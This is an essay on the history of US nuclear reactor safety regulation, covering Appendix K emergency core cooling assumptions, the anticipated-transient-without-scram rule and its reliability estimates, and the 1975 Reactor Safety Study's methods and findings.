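The AEC dealt with this in an appendix to the rule, which specified how to build the model. NRC staff later counted about 40 required and acceptable features, and at first the rule allowed no other method. eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* lists them. The analyst must assume, among other things, that:

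- The reactor has been running continuously at 1.02 times its licensed power, in case the instruments read low.
- Fission products give off 1.2 times as much decay heat as a 1971 draft industry standard predicts for a reactor that has run forever.
- The pipe breaks instantly. The analyst tries a range of break sizes and at least three rates of outflow, looking for the worst combination.
- In a pressurized-water reactor with a break in the pipe that returns water to the vessel, all emergency water injected during the bypass period is lost.
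- Once the model predicts that normal boiling has stopped cooling part of a fuel rod, it cannot start again there until the water returns, even if the calculated conditions would allow it.
- If the water rises through the core at less than one inch per second, only steam cools the fuel.
- The cladding never runs short of steam to react with, and if a tube bursts, its inside reacts too.

The two allowances for heat multiply, so the modeled cooling has to remove 1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224 times the standard's decay heat. For a plant making 1,000 megawatts of electricity, that raises the decay heat at shutdown from about 200 megawatts to about 245. The bypass assumption is also more pessimistic than the semiscale result, because the analyst has to treat all the injected water as lost until bypass ends, while the Idaho researchers lost 90 percent. But the analyst still has to justify when bypass ends,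 and an optimistic estimate of that time could undo much of the caution.

The steam-only assumption also matters because the core refills slowly. At one inch per second, water takes 144 seconds to reach the top of a 144-inch core, and the fuel there keeps heating up in the meantime.

Appendix K also requires the analyst to assume the single equipment failure that would most impair emergency cooling, and to rely only on the equipment that remains. This rule, the single-failure criterion, forces designers to install backups but does not account for reliability. Two mediocre pumps pass if either can cool the core alone, but one pump fails the test however reliable it is. The criterion also does not require the analyst to assume that both pumps fail independently, or that an operator turns both off.

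The rule led some reactor designers to make significant changes to their fuel assemblies, and one utility to close an older plant rather than pay for the backfits. The AEC also substantially increased its research budget to find out whether emergency cooling worked.

### What the experiments found

Idaho National Laboratory ran its LOFT tests in the late 1970s and 1980s. The LOFT reactor had a nuclear core in place of the electric heaters used in the semiscale tests. Researchers simulated various pipe breaks and tested how well the emergency cooling worked. The NRC counts these tests among the most important research on the subject. Because LOFT was much smaller than a commercial plant, engineers still needed computer models to extend results from test facilities to commercial plants.

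By 1988, the NRC was satisfied that the Appendix K method was very cautious. It wrote in the Federal Register (1988) that actual cladding temperatures would be "much lower" than the method predicted. A full-scale test in the 2D/3D program had examined bypass, the problem that surprised the Idaho researchers in 1971, and had shown more margin than researchers expected from the smaller experiments.

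Regulators could not have known this when they wrote the rule. General Electric's internal Reed Report of 1975 found small safety margins and a poor understanding of the accident, and the NRC agreed in 1988 that many of the report's conclusions had been valid at the time. The pessimistic assumptions were a reasonable substitute for knowledge in 1974, but proof that they were pessimistic enough came only after most of the plants they applied to were built or under construction.

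Appendix K also listed as acceptable the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, a formula for how quickly steam and droplets carry heat away from the cladding. Later research showed that it overestimated the cooling under some conditions. The NRC removed it from the list but let companies keep using it in models that had already been approved, because comparisons with more realistic programs showed that those models were still conservative overall. A company would lose this permission if it changed its model and the change lowered the calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more. The compromise was sensible, but it depended on having a realistic calculation for comparison. Without one in 1974, the AEC could only hope that the safety margin in its other assumptions would outweigh an error in one of them.

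### Realistic calculation with stated uncertainty

In September 1988, the NRC gave companies a second option. They could calculate the accident as realistically as possible, compare the model with experiments, estimate the uncertainty, and show a high probability that the plant would stay within the limits. The NRC accepted 95 percent as a high enough probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best estimate of peak cladding temperature is 1,500°F and the analyst is 95 percent sure that the true figure is below 1,800°F. The company would compare 1,800°F with the limit of 2,200°F.

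This method makes the caution visible to a reviewer. With Appendix K, by contrast, an analyst gets one high temperature and cannot tell how much of it comes from the physics and how much from the required assumptions. The NRC admitted that the models were too complicated for anyone to calculate the probability with complete rigor, so it required companies to state their simplifying assumptions. It also required them to report, within 30 days, any error or change that moved the calculated temperature by more than 50°F. Errors in opposite directions are added together, so one of 40°F up and another of 40°F down count as 80°F.

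Companies could keep using Appendix K indefinitely. Some wanted the new method because Appendix K restricted how they ran their reactors, and a lower calculated temperature could justify running them at higher power. One critic, who saw nothing wrong with large safety margins, said the NRC was changing the rule only to save money. The NRC replied that unnecessary margin uses up resources that could improve safety elsewhere, and that an inaccurate picture of the accident could lead to worse equipment and operating procedures. The point about procedures is persuasive, because a calculation that exaggerates the accident can be a good licensing test but a poor guide for the people who would have to manage it.

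Commissioner James Asselstine asked whether the NRC should forbid power increases until it had resolved its severe-accident questions, because the change could allow a 5 to 10 percent increase in the fission products available for release in a core melt. The Commission declined. Its staff had found that a 5 percent power increase added negligible risk, and the Commission argued that the extra fission products were negligible compared with the uncertainty about how much would escape. The comparison with uncertainty is a weak argument, because it could justify larger increases when less is known about a release.

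The evidence of caution also applies mainly to the calculated temperatures, and less to whether the limits of 2,200°F and 17 percent oxidation keep the cladding from turning brittle. Later research raised doubts about those limits. NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new ones because researchers had found additional ways for cladding to become brittle in this accident. The Commission sent the resulting draft rule back to its staff in April 2024, according to the NRC's (2025) response to a petition on the criteria.

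### The accident that mattered most

In 1988, the NRC also justified allowing both methods on the grounds that a large pipe break was so unlikely that the choice between them had little effect on public risk. This was an awkward conclusion after 135 days of hearings and many years of research. The large break had dominated the rule because it was the most demanding test of emergency cooling. Smaller breaks were more likely, but they did not set the limits on a plant's design, so it was easy to assume that a plant designed for a large break could also handle them. The NRC pressed the industry for more realistic small-break calculations only after Three Mile Island, where operators cut back emergency cooling that was working.

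The work on large breaks was still useful, because equipment that can refill a reactor after its largest pipe breaks can supply plenty of water for a smaller leak, provided it starts at the right pressure and operators leave it on. The AEC also had no reliable estimate in 1972 of how often pipes of different sizes would break. Choosing the most severe break was a defensible way to size the pumps, but a poor way to decide which accidents to study most.

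Tests at LOFT could not correct that choice, because researchers started with a break and measured what happened next. Even a perfect series of tests would not have shown how often such a break occurs or whether some other accident sequence is more likely to melt the core. To answer those questions, the regulators had to compare accidents by frequency as well as severity.

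## Setting a number for failure to shut down, 1969 to 1984

In 1973 the AEC's staff tried to use frequency to regulate one kind of accident, a failure to shut the reactor down after a routine disturbance. Engineers could count the disturbances, because each reactor had several a year, but failures to shut down were so rare that the staff's main estimate came to depend on one set of faulty relays in Germany.

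### When the rods stay out

A scram is a rapid reactor shutdown. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, drop into the core or are driven up into it by hydraulic pressure, and the chain reaction stops within seconds. Sensors trigger a scram automatically when the pressure, power or water level is too far from normal.

Most scrams follow routine disturbances, such as the turbine shutting off, a feedwater pump stopping, or the plant losing its connection to the grid. Engineers call these anticipated transients because they expect them in ordinary operation. Plants of the 1970s averaged about ten a year in their first five years. Once the control rods go in, standby cooling can handle the decay heat. In an anticipated transient without scram, or ATWS, the rods do not go in, and the reactor keeps producing far more heat than standby cooling can remove.

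In a pressurized-water reactor, the steam generators can boil dry in less than two minutes, and the pressure around the core then rises very fast. According to the NRC's 2003 review, *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, operators have 47 to 100 seconds, depending on the reactor's manufacturer, before the pressure exceeds the limit the staff considered acceptable. Above that limit, valves may deform, and operators may be unable to inject water containing boron, which also absorbs neutrons.

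A boiling-water reactor sends excess steam into a pool inside the containment. In the worst cases, operators have about two minutes to start injecting boron before the pool gets too hot. If the pool overheats, the containment could fail while the core is still intact. The AEC's siting method had instead assumed a melted core inside an intact containment.

### Epler's warning

Designers gave the scram system redundant sensors and separate channels so that no single fault could block a shutdown. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the ACRS, pointed out that a common-cause failure could defeat all the channels together. The staff asked the reactor manufacturers to study the problem. The manufacturers replied that a failed scram might burst the reactor vessel or its piping, but that the probability was negligible.

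A similar failure had already occurred in 1963 at the Kahl reactor in Germany, according to *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978), the NRC staff's main report on the subject. Workers at Kahl replaced all the scram relays with new ones. Electric current held the relays closed, so any loss of power would open them and start a scram, a fail-safe design. But the factory had not cured the relays' protective coating properly, and in service, heat from the coils hardened the coating and stuck the contacts closed. About two weeks later, a routine test found that all or nearly all of the relays had failed.

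The new relays had passed a test before the reactor restarted, because the test was not designed to detect a coating that would harden later. That type of relay had worked well for years, and the trouble apparently began when the manufacturer moved production to another factory. Redundancy did not help, because every channel used the same type of relay. In 1971, workers found the same fault in some relays at Monticello, a new nuclear plant in Minnesota, before it started up.

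### One in ten million

The AEC's staff published its position in September 1973 in a report known as WASH-1270. Ernst (1978), in *Draft Summary of ATWS Value-Impact Analyses*, an internal NRC memo, explains how the staff had derived its numerical objective:

1. The country should have no more than one serious reactor accident, meaning one that exceeded the siting rule's dose guidelines, in 1,000 years.
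2. The country would eventually have 1,000 reactors, which would accumulate a million reactor-years in 1,000 years. Each reactor could therefore have a serious accident no more than once in a million years, or 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year.
3. Other accidents had to share this allowance, so the staff gave ATWS a tenth of it, or 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year.

Anyone can check this arithmetic, but all three inputs were choices or forecasts. By 1978 the staff thought the country might have about 500 reactors in 2000, but it had about a hundred. With a hundred reactors, the same thousand-year goal allows each one an accident rate of 10⁻⁵, ten times higher. In its published report of April 1978, the staff also wrote that one in a million was a widely used objective whose "genesis is unclear", so the derivation may have justified a number that people were already using.

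WASH-1270 assumed one transient per reactor-year, so meeting the objective would take a scram system that failed no more than once in ten million demands. The staff doubted that anyone could build a single system that reliable, or prove that it was. They wanted future plants to have a second, independent shutdown system of a different design. For plants whose owners had applied for construction permits since early 1968, they wanted any changes the plants needed to survive a failed scram. The staff later dropped the proposal for a second system in future plants, and by 1978 no one had proposed a completely acceptable design for such a system.

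In 1978 the staff also relaxed the objective for ATWS to 10⁻⁶. Ernst explained that there would be fewer reactors and that many core melts would not exceed the dose guidelines. He described the new figure as an "aiming point" that individual plants did not have to show they met. The staff still concluded that many existing plants missed it.

### One failure on record

To reach that conclusion, the staff had to estimate how often a scram would fail. One method is to combine the failure rates of individual parts using a fault tree, a diagram of how part failures can lead to system failure. The staff gave little weight to such estimates because they either left out common-cause failures or included them by arbitrary methods. It preferred to count failures of the scram system as a whole.

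There was very little to count. Commercial light-water reactors in the United States, and similar ones abroad, had run for nearly 700 reactor-years. The staff counted one failure, at Kahl. The estimate works roughly like this:

1. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate. If the expected number is 1.68, there is an even chance of seeing no more than one. The estimate at 50 percent confidence is therefore 1.68/700, or 0.0024 failures per reactor-year. At 95 percent confidence it is 4.74/700, or 0.0068.
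2. A failure stays hidden until someone tests the system or a transient occurs. With monthly tests, it stays hidden for half a month on average, or 1/24 of a year.
3. The chance that the system has already failed when a transient occurs is 0.0024/24, or 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, at 50 percent confidence. At 95 percent it is 2.8 × 10⁻⁴.

The staff's figures were slightly higher, at 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. The staff settled on a range of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per demand and used 3 × 10⁻⁵ in its calculations, partly to allow for improvements in future systems. This was less than a third of its own middle estimate, so the choice did not bias the calculations against the industry.

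About six transients per reactor-year would have serious consequences if the scram failed. Multiplying 6 by the 3 × 10⁻⁵ probability of scram failure gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴ serious events per reactor-year, about 200 times the relaxed objective. A fleet of seventy reactors would have one such event about every seventy years.

Operating experience could not show whether the systems were much better than this. The NRC staff calculated that demonstrating a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per demand with 50 percent confidence would take 58,000 reactor-years of monthly tests without a failure. At 95 percent confidence it would take 250,000 reactor-years, or three million tests, by the same 3/N bound. The staff noted the paradox that highly reliable systems are harder to analyze statistically than unreliable ones, because they produce no failures to study.

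### What the industry wanted to count

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, estimated the failure probability at 3 × 10⁻⁶ per demand at 50 percent confidence, nearly forty times lower than the staff's figure. EPRI assumed no failures in about 110,000 demands, including some 75,000 scrams that it thought naval reactors had performed. The staff objected that the naval records were classified, so nobody could check them openly, and that EPRI had misinterpreted them. The staff also found that EPRI had made an error of a factor of two in applying its own statistical model.

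EPRI left out Kahl because the manufacturer had corrected the fault. The staff answered with the example of a system that can fail in ten ways, each occurring once in 10,000 reactor-years. One of these failures will probably appear within the first 1,000 reactor-years, but correcting it reduces the total failure rate by only 10 percent. Engineers do not know how many faults remain undiscovered, so they cannot tell how much fixing one reduces the failure rate. This is a strong argument for keeping a corrected failure in the record, at least when the record is so short.

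The two sides also disagreed about tests. A test counts as a demand on the scram system, and frequent tests shorten the time a failure can stay hidden. Thadani (1980), in *NRC-EPRI ATWS Meeting Summary*, shows how much this affects the estimate for the electrical part of the system, given one failure in 900 reactor-years:

| Tests per year | Failure probability, 50% confidence | Failure probability, 95% confidence |
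|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 24 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

Every estimate in the table uses the same operating record, but the highest is more than eleven times the lowest. EPRI wanted to assume 100 to 200 tests a year for boiling-water reactors and 24 to 100 for pressurized-water reactors. The staff replied that plants tested the full system only once a month, and that checking one channel reveals little about a failure shared by all of them. Tests might also miss some common-cause failures entirely. If they missed a tenth of them, testing more often would barely improve the system's reliability. Extensive testing could even introduce new faults.

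EPRI also estimated fewer transients than the staff did. It started with 10.59 per reactor-year for pressurized-water reactors and kept the 3.74 that mattered for ATWS. It reduced this to 1.96 by leaving out transients that occurred below a quarter of full power, then to between 1.18 and 1.65, depending on the manufacturer, by assuming that plants would have fewer transients as they aged. The staff estimated about five per reactor-year. It thought that EPRI's list of transients was incomplete and that a few years of data could not support a forecast for forty years.

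*Anticipated transients without scram*, a 1980 article in the journal *Nuclear Safety* on EPRI's work, argued that the models of scram failure were inherently conservative because they predicted significantly more events than had occurred. It also argued that even these models made ATWS an insignificant part of accident risk. The first argument has little force against the staff's working figure of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. At about twenty demands a year, that rate implies 0.4 failures in 700 reactor-years, and the staff had counted one. The staff's 95 percent figure implies about four, but an upper bound should be higher than the number observed.

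On June 28, 1980, operators at Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama tried to shut down the reactor for a routine outage, and 76 of its 185 control rods did not go all the way in. The tank that receives water from the rod drives during a scram could not take enough of it. The operators needed three more scrams and about 15 minutes to insert the remaining rods. Until then, nobody had seen a mechanical failure come close to preventing a scram, and manufacturers had vigorously defended the mechanical part of the system.

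### Salem

On February 22, 1983, Salem 1, a Westinghouse reactor in New Jersey, was running at 20 percent power when it lost a coolant pump and a main feedwater pump. The water level in a steam generator fell too low, and the protection system sent a scram signal. An operator scrammed the reactor by hand at almost the same moment, so nobody noticed that the automatic scram had failed.

After the plant restarted, low water in a steam generator triggered another scram signal on February 25, at 12 percent power, and again the rods did not drop. The operators thought the indicator was faulty. They scrammed the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later, and there was no damage. They had more time at low power than they would have had at full power. No one discovered until February 26 that the automatic scram had also failed on February 22.

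A Westinghouse reactor holds up its control rods with electromagnets. Their current passes through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one drops the rods. The automatic shutdown signal relied on an undervoltage device in each breaker, which was supposed to open the breaker when the device lost power. The devices had little more force than they needed, and poor lubrication and maintenance had made both stick. The manual switch also operated a separate device, the shunt trip, which the automatic system did not use.

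NRC staff members traced the neglect back further at an ACRS (1983) subcommittee meeting that May. Salem had an adequate quality assurance program on paper, but it had no preventive maintenance program for these breakers and had failed to classify the undervoltage device as safety equipment. Westinghouse had not adequately controlled the lubrication instructions it supplied to the plant. The breakers' manufacturers considered them reliable because other industries used them widely, but that experience was mostly with the shunt trip.

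This sort of neglect was hard to represent in a reliability model, because an analyst could not have learned from even a good average failure rate for breakers that one utility was neglecting them. The NRC put the chance of one such breaker failing at about 4 in 1,000, and of both failing at 16 in a million if the failures were independent, but these two failures were not. The task force report in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (Minogue, 1983) acknowledged that past analyses had concentrated on independent failures and "did not foretell" the importance of the common-cause failures that occurred.

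The task force therefore went back to counting failures. It assumed 12 tests and 8 transients a year, or 20 demands on the shutdown system per reactor-year. Westinghouse plants had run for 249 reactor-years in the United States, or nearly 5,000 demands. The task force counted the two events at Salem as one failure, which gave a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per demand, about seven times the estimate the staff had been using. Counting the events separately would have doubled the rate.

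Roger Mattson, who led the NRC's study of Salem's wider implications, told the ACRS subcommittee that the estimate would return to its old value once plants had made all the recommended fixes. EPRI had reasoned similarly about Kahl, and the staff had rejected that reasoning. The staff was more cautious in its July paper, writing that it was not convinced that the problem was fixed or that no other potential common-cause failure remained.

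Epler attended the meeting as a consultant. The staff was considering telling operators to scram by hand whenever they saw a scram signal, without first checking whether the automatic system had worked. He objected that this would hide failures of the automatic system. The staff answered that operators should not troubleshoot while the reactor was at power, and that they could check afterward. Shutting down first is surely right, but Epler's worry was reasonable, since a prompt manual scram had hidden the failure of February 22. An unnoticed failure would also be missing from the record the staff used to estimate reliability.

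### Requiring equipment

The NRC had published three alternative rules for comment in 1981. The staff's version required an analysis of each plant. Joseph Hendrie, a former NRC chairman, favored a program to keep important systems reliable, along with some new equipment. A group of utilities proposed a list of equipment for each manufacturer's reactors, although most utilities that commented wanted no rule.

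The task force chose the utilities' approach and added to the list. It worried that the staff's approach would lead to open-ended analysis and might never reduce the risk. It also set a goal of about 10⁻⁵ core melts from ATWS per reactor-year, but did not make it a requirement because meeting it might be too expensive for some plants. Over ten years, the staff's numerical objective went from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, though the definition of the event also changed.

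Cost strongly influenced the list. The task force valued preventing one ATWS accident at $10 billion. At Westinghouse plants, separate equipment to shut off the turbine and start backup feedwater would reduce the estimated accident frequency by 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Over about thirty years, that reduction was worth $9.4 million, and the equipment would cost $2.8 million. Automatic boron injection at existing boiling-water plants was worth $2.8 million but would cost $22.5 million, so the task force left it out.

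The Commission issued the final rule, Section 50.62 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in June 1984. It required:

- At all pressurized-water plants, equipment independent of the scram system that shuts off the turbine and starts backup feedwater.
- At pressurized-water plants built by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox, a second scram system of a different design as well.
- At boiling-water plants, a second way to trigger the control rods, a minimum capacity for injecting boron, and automatic shutoff of the pumps that circulate water through the core. Stopping these pumps reduces the reactor's power to about 30 percent within a minute or so.

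An inspector could check whether a plant had this equipment, but nobody could have verified a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. In the draft that Minogue forwarded, the staff acknowledged that the Commission and the industry disagreed considerably about the right value for scram reliability. They suggested that each company choose its own benchmark and compare new data with it. The Commission recommended, but did not require, a reliability program and fewer unnecessary scrams.

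William Kerr, who chaired the ACRS subcommittee, had asked how a second scram system would solve a problem caused by poor maintenance and management. The staff answered that different equipment would make the plant less sensitive to one shared fault, and that other programs would deal with maintenance. In December 1984, the NRC decided not to require the second system at Westinghouse plants, even though Salem was a Westinghouse plant. The task force had estimated the system's benefit at $1.1 million and its cost at $1 million. Westinghouse plants were also better able to withstand the pressure from a failed scram.

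### How well the rule worked

In its 2003 review, the NRC concluded that the rule had been effective. Plants had installed the equipment, mostly between 1986 and 1990, for about $166 million, less than half what the agency had expected. No scram system had failed completely since 1984. The average ATWS risk was below 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year for each manufacturer's plants.

Much of the improvement came from reducing scrams, which the Commission had recommended but not required. Automatic scrams fell from about four per reactor-year in 1983 to 0.5 from 1997 on, which alone reduced the frequency of ATWS by a factor of eight. The reviewers inferred that this had reduced the risk more than the required equipment for coping with a failed scram had.

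The evidence that scram systems had become more reliable is weaker, because it depends on the method:

| Method and data | Failure probability, Westinghouse | Failure probability, boiling-water |
|---|---|---|
| Counting system failures, before the rule | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Counting system failures, updated to 1995 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Modeling components, 1984 to 1995 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

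The Westinghouse failure rate based on counted failures fell by half because the number of demands rose from 4,975 to 10,182 without another failure. The component models give much lower rates, but their data start in 1984 and so leave out Salem and Browns Ferry. The reviewers used the lower rates to calculate the risk. With the updated count-based rate for boiling-water plants, the result would have been about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, twice the goal. That calculation treats the Browns Ferry fault as if it had never been fixed, so the disagreement over Kahl was still unresolved.

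Estimates of operator error varied even more. In a sample of 33 boiling-water plants, analysts put the chance that operators would fail to start boron injection at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2, although the plants had similar designs, procedures and training. Utilities were also keeping fuel in the reactor longer, which had distorted some fuel assemblies. In some cases control rods had gone in slowly or stopped partway, a kind of failure nobody had considered when the NRC wrote the rule.

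## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and its critics

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact probability of the worst reactor accident, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1972 the agency set up a team to estimate that probability. The team had no core melts to count, so it calculated how often smaller failures, such as pumps not starting and valves left in the wrong position, would coincide and cause one.

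The *Reactor Safety Study* is often called WASH-1400, after its document number. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, directed it, and Saul Levine of the AEC managed it from day to day. Sixty people worked on it over three years, at a cost of about $4 million. The NRC took over the project when it replaced the AEC, and published the final report in October 1975.

The study's official purpose was to help the AEC advise Congress on whether to extend the 1957 insurance law. According to a short NRC history of the project, some AEC officials also hoped to prove that reactors were safe by comparing core melts with other catastrophes. But the AEC conceded in its August 1972 instructions to the team that existing knowledge probably would not allow a complete analysis.

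### Event trees and fault trees

By 1971, NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault trees to calculate the probability of complicated equipment failures, according to the NRC blog post *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). Rasmussen's team planned to rely on them but soon found them poorly suited to tracing an accident through several interdependent safety systems. The team added event trees, which it adapted from the decision trees that businesses use.

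An event tree starts with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe. It then splits at each safety system that could affect the outcome, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each complete path through the tree is an accident sequence. To find how often a sequence occurs, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the path.

Four safety systems give 16 possible paths, but many of them make no physical sense. If the plant has no electricity, the analyst doesn't need to ask whether the electric pumps work. In the NRC study's illustration, this one dependency removes about half the paths. The full set of trees for one of the plants had about 130,000 conceivable sequences, so the team had to eliminate most of them as either physically meaningless or too improbable to matter.

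A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backward to its causes. Emergency equipment needs alternating current to run and direct current for its controls, so losing either one disables it. If each fails once in 1,000 tries, the analyst adds the two probabilities and gets about 1 in 500. The plant loses alternating current only if the outside grid and its own diesel generators both fail, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities of those two failures. The analyst keeps tracing causes back to failures common enough for someone to have recorded them.

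### A small example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Two pumps can each supply enough water to save the core, and each fails once in 100 tries. If they fail independently, both will fail together once in 10,000 tries. Sprays in the containment wash radioactive material out of the air, and they also fail once in 100 tries.

Now suppose that the pumps and the sprays all draw their water through one valve, and that a maintenance crew leaves it closed once in 1,000 times. The frequencies per reactor-year are approximately:

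| What happens after the break | Independent failures only | With the shared valve |
|---|---|---|
| At least one pump works, and the core survives | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both pumps fail, but the sprays work: core melt, smaller release | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| The pumps and the sprays all fail: core melt, large release | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| All core melts | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 900,000 |

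The valve makes a core melt eleven times as likely. It makes a large release a thousand times as likely, because when closed it also disables the equipment that would have limited the damage. A third pump would hardly reduce the risk.

An analyst who knows about the valve can include it in the fault tree and get the right answer. If nobody has noticed the valve, the analyst will calculate the figures in the middle column and have no reason to doubt them.

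### Finding the failure rates

Reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years, too little to provide failure rates for most parts. Rasmussen's team therefore borrowed records from other industries, mainly coal and oil power plants and chemical plants, where similar pumps and valves do similar work. The team raised the failure rates for equipment that would operate in radiation and hot steam during an accident.

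Most of the failure rates were uncertain by a factor of 3 or 10 in either direction, and a few by a factor of 30. The team used a Monte Carlo calculation to combine these uncertainties. A computer picked a value at random from each part's range, calculated the system's failure probability, and repeated this many times to show how widely the answers varied.

There was even less data on human error, so the team had to rely partly on judgment. After a large pipe break, for example, operators have to realign the emergency cooling system after its first injection of water, and their mistakes were the main reason the next stage of cooling might fail. Human error, testing and maintenance contributed substantially to the failure of about half the systems in the study.

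Rasmussen's team could check its predictions against experience for only two systems, and both predictions were within about a factor of two. The head of a British reliability service wrote that the service's predictions for some 50 system elements had come within a factor of four of the observed failure rates. But GAO had reviewed military and space projects and concluded that nobody could accurately predict the reliability of major new systems. Rasmussen's team replied that reactor systems were made of familiar parts. This is a fair answer for a single part, such as a pump, but the successful checks covered individual systems, and the study's main risk estimate required combining many systems in accidents that nobody had seen.

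### From a melted core to the public

Rasmussen's team assumed that the containment would eventually fail after any core melt, whereas the AEC's siting rule had assumed that it would stay intact. The team studied how and when it would fail, and sorted the possible releases into nine categories for pressurized-water reactors and five for boiling-water reactors. In one of the worst, molten fuel falls into water and causes a steam explosion that bursts both the reactor vessel and the containment. In a much milder one, the core melts through the concrete floor, and the soil traps most of the radioactive material.

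The team then calculated who would be exposed. It took 90 weather samples from records at six typical sites and used census data for 68 actual or planned sites. It assumed that people downwind within about 25 miles would evacuate, at speeds based on evacuations from other kinds of disaster. For each combination of release, weather and number of people exposed, it multiplied the three probabilities.

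The team treated a large release, bad weather and a crowded area downwind as independent factors. Because a disaster required all three at once, the team could show that a core melt would usually do little harm outside the plant. This improved on WASH-740, which had described the worst case without showing how unusual it would be.

### What the study found

The team analyzed in detail Surry 1, a pressurized-water reactor in Virginia, and Peach Bottom 2, a boiling-water reactor in Pennsylvania. It estimated 6 × 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year at Surry and 3 × 10⁻⁵ at Peach Bottom, and rounded the average to 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 20,000. Engineers now call this kind of figure the core damage frequency, the sum of the frequencies of all accident sequences that damage the core.

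At that rate, a hundred reactors would have one core melt about every 200 years. The study's upper bound was 3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one every 33 years for the same fleet. The team applied its results to a hundred reactors because it reasoned that newer plants should be safer than the two it had studied, but it recommended more work on how much plants differ.

The team tested its estimate against the operating record. Commercial and military reactors had together run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public, and the team took this to mean a rate below 1 in 1,000 reactor-years. The 3/N rule gives a 95 percent upper bound of 1.5 in 1,000 reactor-years, thirty times the study's estimate. The team added that small accidents are usually much more common than large ones, and commercial reactors had not had even small ones. The argument is reasonable, but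 it relies on an analogy with other industries, and many of the 2,000 reactor-years came from military reactors with different designs.

The most useful result was the ranking of accidents. The table shows the estimates for Surry:

| Size of the break | Breaks per reactor-year | Resulting core melts per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6 inches across | 1 in 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 to 6 inches | 3 in 10,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
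| Half an inch to 2 inches | 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The largest breaks, the main subject of the emergency cooling hearings, caused only about 5 percent of the estimated core melts at Surry. Emergency cooling was nearly as likely to fail after a small break as after a large one, and small breaks were ten times as common. At Peach Bottom, pipe breaks of any size added little to the risk, almost all of which came from routine disturbances after which the plant might fail to remove the decay heat or to shut down quickly.

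The team also found specific weaknesses that designers could fix. At Surry, two check valves in series separated the reactor from emergency cooling pipes that could withstand only about a quarter of its pressure. The plant had no test to detect whether the first valve had failed open. If it had, and the second valve then ruptured, the pressure would almost certainly burst the pipes in a building outside the containment. The break would drain the reactor and disable part of the emergency cooling, and the escaping radioactive material would bypass the containment.

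The team estimated that this accident would happen 4 times in a million reactor-years. That was less than a tenth of Surry's core-melt frequency, but the accident was the main contributor to large releases there. Testing each valve monthly would make it about twenty times less likely. The advice to test was good even if the estimate was off by a factor of ten, because it came from understanding how the pipes were connected.

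### Shared causes and missing accidents

Rasmussen's team knew that ignoring common-cause failures could make its results meaninglessly small, as had happened in earlier reliability studies. To account for them, it estimated, for example, how often Surry's backup feedwater system, which removes decay heat, would fail with and without power from the grid. The estimates were 4 failures in 100,000 tries with grid power and 15 without it. Without grid power, some of the pumps would need the diesel generators, and Surry's two reactors shared one of those.

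Critics doubted that anyone could find every shared cause that might make several parts fail together. The study team answered that it did not need to, because in most of the important sequences a single system failure was enough to melt the core, and a single broken part or human error was often enough to disable that system. Finding another shared cause would therefore not change these sequences much.

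This answer is good for the sequences the team kept, but weaker for those the team set aside because they required several unlikely failures at once. An unknown shared cause could make such a combination far more likely than it looked.

The team's treatment of earthquakes shows how much could depend on a guess. It estimated that a certain earthquake had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling any one safety system, and assumed that losing two would melt the core. The chance of losing both would be 1 in a million if the failures were independent, and 1 in 1,000 if they always occurred together. Lacking better information, the team took the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 3 in 100,000, and allowed for a factor of thirty error either way. It concluded that earthquakes contributed little to the total risk.

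In March 1975, before the study was finished, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged hundreds of safety-related electrical cables. The study team had judged, without calculating the risk, that fires were not an important cause of core melts. It then used the Browns Ferry fire to estimate that fires would cause about one core melt per 100,000 reactor-years, a fifth of the frequency from all other causes combined. The team argued that this was within the study's uncertainty, so its original judgment still held, but acknowledged that the conclusion might not apply to other fires.

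A fifth is small compared with the other uncertainties, but the fire was still worrying because the team had considered this kind of accident and left it out of its calculation. It turned out to matter about as much as some of the accidents the team had included. The team also left out sabotage because it could find no convincing way to estimate how likely an attempt was.

### Reactors and meteorites

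Most readers saw only the executive summary, which compared reactors with other hazards. By its estimates, with a hundred plants running, an accident that killed 1,000 or more people would happen about once in a million years, about as often as a meteorite would kill that many in a US population center. For people living near a plant, the chance of dying in a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion a year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident. When the report came out, the NRC's chairman called it "a soundly based and impressive work".

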